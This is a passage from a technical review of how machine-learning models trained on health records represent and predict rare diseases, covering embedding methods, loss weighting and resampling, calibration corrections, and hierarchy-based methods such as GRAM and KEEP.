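Neural networks do not avoid the problem by learning from patients one at a time. Levy and Goldberg analysed skip-gram, a popular method that learns embeddings by predicting which words appear near each other. For every real pair of words, training raises the dot product of their embeddings. It also draws k random pairs and lowers theirs. If n is the real count for a pair and e the count expected by chance, the two effects balance when the dot product equals

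log(n / e) − log k,

which is the PMI minus a constant. This holds exactly only if the embeddings are long enough to fit every pair separately. With shorter ones, the method fits frequent pairs better than infrequent ones. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, later found that much of the apparent advantage of neural methods over counting came from design choices and settings that also work for counting.

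That result describes where training ends up if it runs long enough, but a rare code may never get there. A network adjusts a code's random starting numbers mainly when it processes a patient who has that code. Suppose each number starts between −1 and 1 and one patient can move it by at most 0.001. After one pass through the data, each of disease A's numbers has moved by at most 0.02, so its embedding is still almost entirely random. The numbers for a disease with 50,000 patients could each have moved by as much as 50.

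An embedding like this can still look meaningful because it always has a nearest neighbour. Among 4,000 random lists of 128 numbers, the one most similar to any given list usually has a cosine similarity of about 0.3. A developer who looked up disease A might mistake a similarity of that size for a weak medical relationship.

More passes let the network adjust further, but only to the same 20 patients. After 50 passes, the numbers for disease A could have moved by 1, far enough from their random starting values to fit those patients closely. If three of them happened to have broken a wrist, the network may learn to associate wrist fractures with the disease. Developers often stop training when predictions for held-out patients no longer improve, but common diseases dominate that measure, so the stopping point may be wrong for rare ones.

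### What researchers have measured

There is little direct evidence about the embeddings of rare codes. Zhao and colleagues, whose UDC method adds text descriptions of diseases, plotted disease embeddings from MIMIC-III before and after applying it. The rare diseases were scattered almost at random before UDC and formed tight clusters afterwards. Undertrained embeddings should look scattered in this way, but the plot is only an illustration. It reduces each embedding to two dimensions, "rare" means infrequent in the dataset, and the paper does not measure whether neighbouring diseases are medically related. Some of the clustering may also arise because UDC uses a single network to produce all the rare-disease embeddings.

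Ayala Solares, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer Learning in Electronic Health Records through Clinical Concept Embedding*, trained five kinds of embedding on the records of 3.1 million British patients. One came from BEHRT, a Transformer trained to fill in hidden diagnoses. In three of the other four, the nearest neighbour of high blood pressure was a closely related condition, such as hypertensive heart disease. In the BEHRT embedding, the nearest neighbour was deliberate self-poisoning with a group of drugs that includes sedatives and epilepsy medicines, and the second nearest was Down syndrome. The researchers see this as a sign that BEHRT represents rare conditions poorly.

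One disease's list of neighbours is weak evidence, and some entries further down, such as depression, are common conditions. BEHRT's embeddings gave the highest average precision (a measure much like AUPRC) on all three of the study's prediction tasks: high blood pressure, soft tissue disorders and abdominal pain. A developer who tested only common outcomes like these would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

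The most detailed measurements seem to contradict the idea that rare codes have poor embeddings. Lee and Sun (2019), in *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings*, trained skip-gram on 348,566 medical abstracts three times, from different random starts. They measured each concept's stability as the share of its ten nearest neighbours that were the same all three times. Most concepts that occurred more than 1,000 times kept over half of their neighbours. Stability ranged from none to complete among concepts that occurred fewer than 100 times, but more than half of these also kept over half of their neighbours. "Knee joint operation", with 32 occurrences, was as stable as "anaesthesia procedure", with 10,377. Across all concepts, the correlation between frequency and stability was only about 0.2.

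Stability depended more on how consistent a concept's neighbouring words were. Lee and Sun measured this with normalised entropy, which is 1 when the neighbouring words are spread evenly and close to 0 when a few dominate. Its correlation with stability was −0.59 when the training text included ordinary words and −0.48 when it included only medical concepts. This suggests that a rare disease with a distinctive, consistent pattern may need fewer examples than one that looks different each time.

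However, a stable embedding can still be wrong. All three runs used the same abstracts, so a coincidence in the text would appear in every run. If three of disease A's patients have an unrelated symptom by chance, retraining on the same patients will reproduce the false association. The study also excluded the rarest concepts, those with fewer than five occurrences, and used medical abstracts rather than patient records.

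A better test would be to retrain the models on different samples of patients and report the results by disease frequency. Ayala Solares and colleagues came close to this when they retrained each model ten times on each of several fractions of the data, from 20% to 100%, and measured how much the similarities between codes varied. But they averaged the results over all pairs of codes, and their separate test of variation between runs used three of the most common codes.

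### What makes the counts even smaller

Disease A has 20 patients, but counting co-occurrences by visit rather than by patient can leave it with far fewer than its patients' records contain. In the British data, the average visit had 1.36 diagnosis codes and the median visit had one. A visit with a single code contributes no pairs. A patient with 18 visits and a different diagnosis at each would contribute no pairs when counting by visit, but 153 when counting over the whole history.

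For this reason, Elhussein and colleagues count co-occurrences over whole histories. The drawback is that a broken arm at age 10 counts as co-occurring with a disease diagnosed at 60. They say that counting by visit could give more detail if there were enough data. The 30-day window described earlier is a compromise between the two. Elhussein and colleagues also apply the two-code rule, which can shrink a group of 20.

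Patients with the same disease can also differ. Fabry disease may mainly affect the heart in one person and the kidneys in another. Suppose disease A has two forms with ten patients each, and the symptom is three times as common as usual in only one of them. The chance that at most one patient has both the disease and the symptom then rises from 18% to 39%. With 50,000 patients, there would be enough people with each form for a model to learn both patterns.

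Privacy rules remove small counts. *Columbia Open Health Data, clinical concept prevalence and co-occurrence* describes a public set of counts from a New York hospital system. The researchers left out every diagnosis, drug or procedure with a count of 10 or fewer, because they could help someone identify a patient. Disease A, with 20 patients, would be included. But if a hospital applied the same limit to pairs of codes, disease A would keep only its associations with codes that more than half of its patients have.

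The Columbia researchers also randomised the remaining counts, using a method that typically replaces each count with a random draw from a Poisson distribution whose average is that count. *Columbia Open Health Data for COVID-19 Research*, a later version, reports no significant difference between the randomised and true counts. This may be true for the dataset as a whole, since a count of 2,500 typically changes by only 2%. But a count of 3 becomes 0 or 1 about 20% of the time.

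Hospitals can share tables of counts without sharing patients' records, which should help with rare diseases, but the results depend on when they combine the counts. Suppose that disease A's 20 patients are spread evenly over ten hospitals, two at each, and that each hospital has 100,000 patients. Chance predicts 0.1 patients with both the disease and the symptom at each hospital, so a single such patient looks like a tenfold association. Adding the counts together before calculating PMI avoids this. *Automated Hierarchical Graph Construction for Multi-source Electronic Health Records* calculates PMI and embeddings separately for each institution.

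### Whether more data would solve the problem

A larger dataset would help a lot with small counts for many diseases. With ten million patients, disease A would have 200. About 10 of them would also have the symptom by chance, or about 30 if it were three times as common among them. A cutoff of 20 would then miss fewer than 2% of real associations of this strength and let through only about 0.3% of unrelated codes. In GloVe, the weight of the real association would rise from 0.07 to 0.41.

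More data would not eliminate the chance overlaps with rare codes. About 900 of the 5,000 unrelated rare codes would share at least one patient with disease A, up from about 100. A single shared patient would look like a fivefold association instead of a fiftyfold one, but even a fivefold association is stronger than the real threefold one. More data therefore works best with a method that accounts for the size of the counts.

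In one large study, rare codes evidently did little harm to prediction, but the study did not test predictions of rare diseases. *Comparing natural language processing representations of coded disease sequences for prediction* (Beaney, Jha and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 6.3 million people in England who had at least two long-term conditions. Its models performed about equally well whether they were trained on 9,462 detailed codes, which must include many infrequent ones, or on 212 broad disease categories. The models had to predict death, emergency care, high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and the researchers chose the three diseases partly because they are common. The embeddings of rare codes could therefore have been poor without affecting those results much.

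More records also do not correct errors that recur in all of them. If a hospital files several diseases under one code, data from ten times as many patients will give a more precise average of those diseases without distinguishing between them. Similarly, if doctors recognise only the severe cases of a disease, a larger dataset will describe those cases more accurately but still miss the milder ones.

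For the rarest diseases, there may not be enough patients anywhere. The dataset behind the newer Curiosity model covers 191 million patients, so it would include about 3,800 people with disease A but only about 19 with a disease that affects one person in ten million.

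## Why training on all patients favours common diseases

A model can predict a rare disease badly even when the dataset has enough patients with that disease to learn from. Training usually minimises the average error over all patients and diseases, and a disease with few patients contributes so little to this average that the model can do badly on it and still have a low average error.

### How prevalence sets a disease's share of the error

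Most models that estimate whether a patient has a disease minimise binary cross-entropy. If y is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for a patient without it, and p is the predicted probability, the loss for that patient is

−[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)].

Log loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A patient with the disease adds 0.7 nats to the loss if the model gave the disease a probability of 50%, and 4.6 nats if it gave 1%.

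A model that learns nothing from the records can still predict the prevalence, r, for every patient. Its average loss is −[r × log r + (1 − r) × log(1 − r)]. Perfect predictions would have zero loss, so this is also the largest possible improvement over that model.

| Prevalence | Average loss per patient | The same loss divided by the number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 5.6 |
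| 0.1% | 0.0079 | 7.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.0010 | 10.2 |

Each case of the rarest disease adds about three times as much to the total loss as each case of the most common one, but there are a thousand times fewer of them. Predicting the rarest disease perfectly would therefore lower the total loss only as much as cutting the loss on the most common disease by about 0.3%.

### Where diseases compete

This matters only when diseases share parts of a model. If each disease had its own model, dividing its loss by 300 would not change the parameter values that minimise it.

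In a network that predicts many diseases, the diseases share most of the parameters. The network condenses a patient's record into a short list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into a probability for each disease. If the list is too short to hold everything useful, training keeps whatever lowers the total loss most. The network also adjusts its parameters after each small batch of patients. In batches of 256, a disease with a prevalence of 10% has about 26 cases per batch, while a disease with a prevalence of 0.01% has a case in only about one batch in 40. In the other 39, the rare disease's part of the loss does little except lower its predicted probability slightly.

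Developers penalise large weights to prevent overfitting, and they may also apply the same penalty to every disease. Suppose half of all patients have a symptom that multiplies the odds of a disease by 1.5, and the developers add 0.0005 × w² to the average loss, where w is the symptom's weight. For a disease with a prevalence of 10%, the model learns a factor of about 1.47. For one with a prevalence of 0.01%, it learns about 1.01, because the penalty is the same but the reduction in average loss from using the right weight is about 900 times smaller.

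Choosing the final model by its total loss also favours common diseases. Suppose one version of a model predicts the 0.01% disease perfectly but has a 1% higher loss on the 10% disease than a second version, which ignores the rare disease. The second version has the lower total loss, because its loss is 0.0010 nats higher on the rare disease but 0.0033 nats lower on the common one.

A thousand rare diseases, each with a prevalence of 0.01%, have a combined loss of about 1 nat, as much as three diseases with a prevalence of 10%. But this combined loss helps the network learn to predict rare diseases only to the extent that the same information is useful for many of them.

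### Changing the weights

The most direct remedy for competition between diseases is to multiply the whole loss for each disease by a weight that is higher for rarer diseases. For a given disease, patients with and without it get the same weight, so the best prediction for each patient is still the true risk. The drawback is that when a disease has only, say, 20 patients, coincidences among them have more influence on the shared parameters.

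The better-known corrections instead give cases of a disease more influence than non-cases. Class weights do this inside the loss:

−[w₁ × y × log p + w₀ × (1 − y) × log(1 − p)].

A common choice is w₁ = 1/(2r) and w₀ = 1/(2(1 − r)), which gives cases and non-cases equal total weight. For a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, one case then counts as much as 999 non-cases. A patient mislabelled as a case because a diagnosis code stayed in the record after a negative test would get the same weight as a true case.

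Random oversampling copies cases until there are as many cases as non-cases. With N₁ cases and N₀ non-cases, each case appears N₀/N₁ times on average, which has the same effect on the average loss as giving each case a weight of N₀/N₁. Developers sometimes overlook this equivalence. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital warning system that avoids oversampling because it would distort the base rate, but gives each case a weight of about 22, which in principle distorts it just as much.

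Random undersampling keeps all the cases and retains each non-case with probability N₁/N₀, the ratio of cases to non-cases, so the two groups end up roughly equal in size. With 1,000 cases in a million patients, it discards about 998,000 of the 999,000 non-cases. For a weak association, keeping one non-case per case roughly doubles the variance of the estimate compared with using all patients, while keeping ten per case adds only about 10%. Undersampling can therefore save a lot of computing with little loss of precision if developers keep about ten non-cases per case instead of one.

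The synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE) invents new cases. It takes a case xᵢ, picks another case xⱼ from among its nearest neighbours (usually five), and creates a patient somewhere between them:

x_new = xᵢ + u × (xⱼ − xᵢ), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.

Interpolating between two patients makes some sense for blood pressure, but less for diagnosis codes. If only one of the two has a code, the synthetic patient might get a value of 0.4 for it. Rounding or a modified version of SMOTE avoids the fractions, but the new patients still combine features of the same few real ones, including coincidental features.

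Focal loss reduces the influence of patients whom the model already predicts well. If pₜ is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, the loss is

−(1 − pₜ)^γ × log pₜ,

where γ is often 2. Suppose the model gives everyone a risk of 0.1%. For a patient without the disease, pₜ is 0.999 and the extra factor is one in a million. For a patient with it, pₜ is 0.001 and the factor is almost 1. Unlike class weights, these factors change as the model learns.

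### What rebalancing does to predicted risks

Training on equal numbers of cases and non-cases multiplies an ideal model's predicted odds by (1 − r)/r, where r is the prevalence of the disease. For a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the factor is 999.

| True risk | Prediction after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 99% |

If the classes are weighted so that patients with and without the disease have equal total weight, a patient at average risk gets a prediction of 50%. Focal loss also distorts predicted risks, but by a different formula. With γ = 2 and no class weights, the prediction that minimises the loss for a true risk of 0.1% is about 7%.

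For class weights and random resampling, the correction is a subtraction. If q is the prediction from the balanced model and p the corrected one, then

log[p/(1 − p)] = log[q/(1 − q)] − log[(1 − r)/r].

At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the last term is 6.9. If the developers only partly balanced the data, the term is the logarithm of the factor by which they raised the odds of being a case.

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, 2022) tested how closely logistic regression follows this pattern. They simulated each of 24 situations 2,000 times and trained models on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount to add to the predicted log-odds to make the predictions right on average. A negative value means the model overestimates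 risk.

| Share of patients with the outcome | Intercept expected from the formula | Median intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 30% | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |

Without balancing, the medians were between −0.05 and 0.03. Re-estimating the intercept on the original data removed nearly all the error, except in one situation where undersampling had left about 25 cases and 25 non-cases for a model with 24 predictors. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, also derived a correction for models trained on balanced data. The correction generally improved calibration without changing the AUROC.

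Copying the same few cases, or generating artificial ones between them, encourages a model to overfit, so that its high predicted risks are too high and its low ones too low. Subtraction cannot correct this excess spread. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the simulations to six algorithms. Recalibration corrected the average prediction in every simulation but left the spread unchanged.

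The formula can also overcorrect, because balancing shifts some algorithms' predictions by less than the formula assumes. *Tipping the Balance*, by Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), compares models with and without balancing on ten clinical datasets. In one of them, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, so the formula gives an intercept of −3.2 after balancing. With oversampling, the intercept was −3.3 for one algorithm, XGBoost, but only −1.4 for another, AutoGluon. Subtracting 3.2 from AutoGluon's log-odds would therefore make its predictions too low.

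Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested gradient boosting with SMOTE on five public datasets and found that the formula did not reduce the average gap between predicted and observed risks (0.090 before applying the formula, 0.096 after). Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing what the cases look like as well as how many there are. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from predictions to observed frequencies in held-out patients, reduced the gap to 0.026. But a disease with only 20 patients leaves few cases to hold out.

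### When rebalancing improves the ranking

Multiplying every patient's odds by 999 does not change how the patients rank by risk. If a model can represent the true risks and has enough data to learn them, balancing only changes which patients pass a fixed cutoff, and developers can get the same result by moving the cutoff.

In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues where the outcome affected 1% of patients, the median model trained on the original data detected none of the cases at a cutoff of 50% predicted risk. Few patients have a true risk that high, so this doesn't show that the model failed to learn. Lowering the cutoff to 1% gave a similar balance of missed cases and false alarms to resampling. The same happened in real data on ovarian tumours, a fifth of which were malignant. Lowering the cutoff from 50% to 19% raised the share of cancers detected from about 30% to around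 70%, about as much as resampling did. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method.

Balancing can change how a model ranks patients by risk if the model is too simple to fit all of them well. Suppose risk rises slowly with age until 60 and then steeply, but the model can only fit a straight line. Giving more weight to cases, who are mostly old, makes the line fit better among older patients and worse among younger ones. Whether this helps depends on which patients the developers need to tell apart.

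Some algorithms also handle rare outcomes badly. In the simulations by Carriero and colleagues where 2% of patients had the outcome, all four types of resampling improved how well support vector machines and random forests ranked patients, but made the ranking worse for XGBoost. For logistic regression, only undersampling noticeably changed the ranking, making it worse. Two algorithms with built-in balancing ranked patients less well than plain logistic regression did.

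Results on real patients are similar. Andersen and colleagues used ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, with outcome rates between 2% and 35%. Balancing raised the AUROC of only one of the 15 models, a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, probably because a random forest trained on so few cases gives many patients nearly tied scores at or near zero, and undersampling spreads the scores out.

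However, the same model's AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19. Undersampling improved the overall ranking of patients but made the top of the list worse. For a rare disease, the top of the list usually matters more, because doctors can test only a few patients.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, argue that earlier work on logistic regression may not apply to more powerful models. They confirm that balancing did not help logistic regression predict deaths in MIMIC-III. Undersampling was especially harmful, lowering the AUPRC from 0.74 to 0.51. They do report benefits from oversampling and class weights in more complex models, including BERT, a Transformer for text.

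Most of these benefits are in F1, which depends on a cutoff. The gains in ranking, measured by AUPRC, are small. Class weights raised AUPRC from 0.822 to 0.824 for a random forest and from 0.800 to 0.810 for BERT, no more than the variation between training runs. Oversampling raised BERT's F1 from 0.74 to 0.78 but lowered its AUPRC. The study did not measure calibration. Its results do not rule out trying class weights on a large network, but they are weak evidence that the weights will help.

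None of these experiments tested an outcome as uncommon as a rare disease. The lowest rate in the medical studies was 1%, 20 times the EU limit for a rare disease. But the smallest simulated datasets had only about 25 cases, similar to the number a hospital has on record for many rare diseases. According to *Imbalanced classification*, a tutorial from the software company Probabl, the usual problems of small datasets appear below 1,000 cases. Weights do not correct this shortage because they do not add patients.

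### RareBERT and RarePT

The studies above predict one outcome at a time, so they do not test whether reweighting helps diseases that compete for shared parameters. Two older rare-disease models come closer to testing this.

Prakash, Chilukuri and colleagues (2021), in *RareBERT*, trained a Transformer on American insurance claims to find patients with X-linked hypophosphatemia, an inherited disorder that weakens bones because the body loses too much phosphate. The data included 3,670 patients with the disease and 263,187 others with related conditions. The model learned two tasks at once: filling in hidden events in a patient's history and classifying the patient. The loss on training pass i was

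Lᵢ = αᵢ × (classification loss) + (hidden-event loss).

The weight αᵢ was the ratio of the hidden-event loss to the classification loss on the previous pass, capped at 70. Losses of 2.0 and 0.05, for example, would give a weight of 40. The paper presents this "adaptive loss" as a way to handle class imbalance, and the cap is close to the ratio of other patients to cases. But the weight multiplies the whole classification loss, so it balances the two tasks and does not favour cases over non-cases.

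The adaptive loss made no real difference to accuracy, though it cut training time from 15 hours to 5. The AUPRC was 79.9% with it and 80.1% without it. On a second condition, a shortage of digestive enzymes from the pancreas, the AUPRC was 96.8% with it and 96.2% without it.

Both versions did far better than Med-BERT, an earlier Transformer, which had an AUPRC of 30.0% on the bone disease. Most of RareBERT's advantage came from other changes to the design. Its AUPRC fell to 64.4% without information about whether each event was a diagnosis, procedure or treatment, and to 70.4% without the timing of events relative to a reference date.

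That date was the first recorded diagnosis for patients with the disease and the end of 2019 for everyone else, so the model may have partly learned to recognise the weeks before a diagnosis. Vitamin D and phosphate supplements, both treatments for the disease, were among the model's strongest predictors, which suggests that doctors already knew about or suspected the disease in some of these patients. The disease was also much more common in this dataset (1.4%) than in the population (about 1 in 20,000), and a lower prevalence would reduce the AUPRC.

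In *A deep learning transformer model predicts high rates of undiagnosed rare disease*, Jordan, Vy and Do (2023) balanced the training data for their model, RarePT, both between diseases and between cases and non-cases. They trained it on 436,407 UK Biobank participants, hiding one diagnosis in each example and having the model predict whether the participant had it. For each of 1,297 diagnosis groups, they used exactly 100 participants with the diagnosis and 100 without it, so that common diagnoses would not dominate the embeddings.

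This gives every included diagnosis equal influence on the shared parameters, but it discards nearly all the examples of common diseases. RarePT was also not trained to predict the rarest diagnoses, because the researchers excluded 273 diagnosis groups with fewer than 100 cases, or about 1 in 4,400 participants. They tested it on 155 groups with a prevalence below 1 in 2,000, but acknowledge that some of these, such as gum inflammation, are common conditions that hospitals seldom record.

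A score of 0.95 or more counted as a positive prediction. Half of the training examples for each diagnosis were cases, so for a diagnosis with a prevalence of 1 in 2,000, the correction above would turn a score of 0.95 into a risk of about 0.9%.

The median odds ratio was 48, meaning that the odds of having the diagnosis were 48 times as high among participants with a positive prediction as among the rest. A model with this odds ratio can still miss most cases. The median number of positive predictions was 2,135 per diagnosis. With that many positive predictions and an odds ratio of 48, the model would find about 38 of 200 recorded cases and miss the other 162. This is only an illustration, because it combines two separate medians. Results also varied widely, and for some diagnoses nearly 40% of positive predictions were correct.

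The model still performed fairly well among 3.3 million patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Jordan and colleagues report a median odds ratio of 31, with a range from 0.41, which is worse than chance, to 4,600. The test is meaningful because the two patient groups differ in country, health and coding practice, but the same team carried it out.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be undiagnosed patients. UK Biobank had relevant laboratory tests for 32 of the diagnoses. Among participants without the diagnosis, a positive prediction was associated with abnormal results in the expected direction for 47 of 75 pairs of diagnosis and test. The association was modest, with a median odds ratio of 1.57 across all 75 pairs. From these results, Jordan and colleagues estimate that 83% of cases are undiagnosed for the median disease. That estimate is probably too high if RarePT also flags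 people whose abnormal results have another cause.

The published results include no comparison between RarePT and a version trained on the original frequencies, so they do not show how much of its performance comes from equal sampling. It would also help to test a version that weights diseases equally but keeps the true ratio of cases to non-cases, because this would reduce the competition between diseases without inflating the predicted risks.

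## Adding disease hierarchies to record data

A disease hierarchy can help where reweighting cannot, because it shows which other diseases may be similar enough to a rare one for a model to learn from. For example, Fabry disease is in category E75, which is part of a larger block of metabolic disorders, E70–E88. If a model represents Fabry disease partly through these broader categories, patients with other diseases in them, such as Gaucher disease in E75, also contribute to the embedding for Fabry disease.

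### GRAM: averaging a code with its ancestors

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *GRAM*, gave a basic embedding e to every code and to every category above it. The embedding that the model actually uses for code i is a weighted average of the code's own basic embedding and those of its ancestors, the categories that contain it:

gᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ × eⱼ.

The weights αᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. A small neural network f compares the code with itself and with each ancestor and gives each a score, and the model converts the scores into weights:

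αᵢⱼ = exp f(eᵢ, eⱼ) / Σₖ exp f(eᵢ, eₖ).

Here is an invented example with embeddings of only two numbers.

| | Basic embedding | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabry disease | [0.9, −0.4] | 0 | 9% |
| E75 | [0.2, 0.6] | 2 | 67% |
| E70–E88 | [0.1, 0.3] | 1 | 24% |

The final embedding for Fabry disease is [0.24, 0.44], which is much closer to E75's embedding than to the disease's own embedding. Training adjusts the embeddings and the scoring network together with a recurrent network, which reads a patient's visits in order and predicts the next diagnoses. Training on the record of a patient with Gaucher disease changes the embedding of E75, and therefore the final embedding for Fabry disease.

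The formula does not include the number of patients with each code, so a rare code gets more weight on its ancestors only if this reduces the error during training. Choi and colleagues show the weights for four codes in a model that predicts heart failure. For high blood pressure, which is very common, nearly all the weight was on the code itself. For "other pneumothorax", a rarely recorded type of collapsed lung, most of the weight was on the highest ancestor. This is the intended pattern, but four codes are too few to show that it holds in general.

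The main test was to predict the diagnoses at the next visit, grouped into 283 categories. The table shows how often a true diagnosis in MIMIC-III was among the model's top 20 guesses, for five groups of categories from rarest to most common.

| Model | Rarest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Most common fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, starting from co-occurrence | 6.7% | 17.9% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 62.7% |
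| GRAM, starting from random numbers | 5.6% | 10.2% | 19.4% | 23.0% | 63.6% |
| Every code replaced by its parent | 5.8% | 13.3% | 24.6% | 26.7% | 63.9% |
| No hierarchy | 4.5% | 7.3% | 18.0% | 23.7% | 62.4% |
| Randomly chosen ancestors | 3.3% | 7.1% | 13.5% | 15.1% | 44.9% |

The best version of GRAM gained more than 10 percentage points in the second-rarest fifth but only about two in the rarest. It started from GloVe embeddings. To make them, the researchers added each code's ancestors to the visit before counting co-occurrences. Most of the gain disappeared when the model didn't start from these embeddings.

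Replacing every code with its parent achieved more than half of GRAM's gain in the two rarest groups and did better than GRAM in the two most common. Much of the benefit therefore came from pooling similar codes, which needs no attention weights. The poor results with random ancestors show that the pooled codes must be related.

Accuracy for the rarest fifth was still very low on a larger dataset of 258,555 patients from a Californian health provider. With five guesses instead of 20, it was 1.5% for GRAM with the co-occurrence start, 0.8% for the network without a hierarchy and 0.4% for GRAM with a random start.

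More recent results for GRAM are mixed. *Import What You Need* (Chen, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, 2026) reran it along with two later methods that use hierarchies, HAP and G-BERT, and averaged AUPRC over diagnosis categories, so a rare category counted as much as a common one. The three methods scored 27.2% to 29.1% on MIMIC-III, below a plain Transformer at 29.8%, but 30.6% to 33.0% on MIMIC-IV, above the Transformer at 29.3%. If hierarchies help most when data are scarce, they should have helped more on MIMIC-III, which is the smaller dataset.

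### KEEP: starting from the hierarchy

KEEP, a method from Elhussein and colleagues, produces embeddings in two steps before any prediction task. The first step uses only the disease hierarchy, and the second adds co-occurrence counts.

For the first step, they use a method from *node2vec* (Grover and Leskovec, 2016). A program starts at one code and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour in the hierarchy, either a parent or a child. One such walk might go from Fabry disease to E75, to Gaucher disease, back to E75 and then up to metabolic disorders. Skip-gram, the word-embedding method described earlier, then treats each walk as a sentence and gives similar embeddings to codes that appear near each other.

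KEEP starts 750 walks of 30 steps from every code, regardless of how many patients have the disease, so Fabry disease gets as much training at this stage as high blood pressure.

KEEP takes its hierarchy from OMOP, a common data format for health records, rather than from ICD. Elhussein and colleagues use only the five levels below the top and merge anything more specific into its parents. They chose this depth because it is about as detailed as ICD. A rare disease below the fifth level therefore has no embedding of its own, and its patients count towards the broader diseases above it.

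The second step starts from these embeddings and minimises

(GloVe error) + λ × Σᵢ |wᵢ − sᵢ|²,

where sᵢ is the embedding of code i from the first step and wᵢ is its current embedding. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the start, and λ sets its strength.

Because GloVe ignores pairs that never occur together, only the penalty affects the vector of a code with no co-occurrences. The penalty is smallest when wᵢ = sᵢ, so the code keeps the vector derived from the hierarchy.

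For other codes, the result is a compromise. Suppose that one number in a code's embedding starts at s, that the value d would fit the co-occurrence counts best, and that the embeddings of the other codes stay fixed. If the numbers in the embedding do not affect each other, the best value is

(F × d + λ × s) / (F + λ).

F is the strength of the evidence from co-occurrence. Each code that occurs with this one adds to F the GloVe weight of the pair times the square of the corresponding number in the other code's embedding. The code moves a fraction F / (F + λ) of the way from s to d.

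The table below assumes GloVe's usual cutoff of 100 and embeddings of 100 numbers, each with an average square of 0.01.

| Code | F | Distance moved if λ = 1 | Distance moved if λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never occurs with another code | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Occurs once with each of 500 codes | 0.16 | 14% | 99% |
| Occurs at least 100 times with each of 5,000 codes | 50 | 98% | nearly 100% |

With λ = 1, the rare code stays near its starting position and the common one moves, as Elhussein and colleagues intend. But they used λ = 0.001. On this calculation, a disease with 20 patients and 25 other codes per patient would move almost all the way to the position that fits its few co-occurrences, including any that arose by chance. Only codes with almost no co-occurrences would stay near their starting positions.

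The real effect may be stronger. The calculation follows the published formula, which adds up the GloVe error over all pairs. If the software averages the error instead, the same λ constrains codes much more tightly.

There is some evidence that KEEP's embeddings stay close to the hierarchy. Elhussein and colleagues compared the similarity of two codes' embeddings with the similarity of their positions in the hierarchy. The correlation was 0.68 for KEEP, 0.70 for node2vec and 0.55 for GloVe. KEEP had the highest correlation with co-occurrence, at 0.62, followed by GloVe at 0.57 and node2vec at 0.46. However, these figures combine codes of all frequencies, so they do not show whether the embeddings of rare codes stay close to the hierarchy.

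### How KEEP performed

The researchers used UK Biobank data to test whether the embeddings reflect known medical relationships. For each of eight conditions, they listed related ones, such as complications and diseases that often accompany it. They counted a method as identifying a related condition if that condition's embedding was more similar to the main condition's embedding than those of 95% of randomly chosen conditions were.

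| Condition | KEEP | GloVe | node2vec | Cui2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Obesity | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| "Prematurity" | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Cui2vec is another method based on co-occurrence. Node2vec probably scores low because complications often belong to a different branch of the hierarchy from the disease that causes them. The label "Prematurity" is misleading, because the code is for premature rupture of membranes, a complication of pregnancy. Here KEEP did worse than either method it combines.

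Across all eight conditions, KEEP had the best mean rank, 2.13, ahead of GloVe and Cui2vec at 2.63 each. The paper's text gives KEEP's mean rank as 1.19, but the individual scores fit the 2.13 in its table.

Elhussein and colleagues also fed the embeddings into a small Transformer for eight prediction tasks. Seven used UK Biobank patients who already had type 2 diabetes, angina or chronic kidney disease. The eighth predicted which MIMIC-IV patients would return within 30 days of leaving the emergency department. These are the AUPRC scores, for which chance level equals the prevalence.

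| Outcome | Prevalence | KEEP | node2vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral vascular disease | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Diabetic kidney disease | 2.8% | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Return to hospital | 3.0% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic nerve damage | 3.4% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Acute kidney failure | 7.0% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Heart attack | 9.6% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 9.7% | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
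| Any diabetic complication | 17.2% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

KEEP had the best mean rank on AUPRC among the 11 methods compared. On AUROC it came second to BioGPT, a language model applied to the disease names. KEEP's largest gain was on the least common outcome, peripheral vascular disease, which is encouraging but only one result. On most of the other tasks, it was at most 0.02 ahead of node2vec, which learns nothing from patient data.

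None of this tests rare diseases. Even the lowest prevalence, 1.7%, is 34 times the EU limit for a rare disease. The tasks also use the embeddings only to describe a patient's past diagnoses, most of which are common, so a poor embedding for Fabry disease would hardly affect the scores.

### Gains by code frequency in 2026 studies

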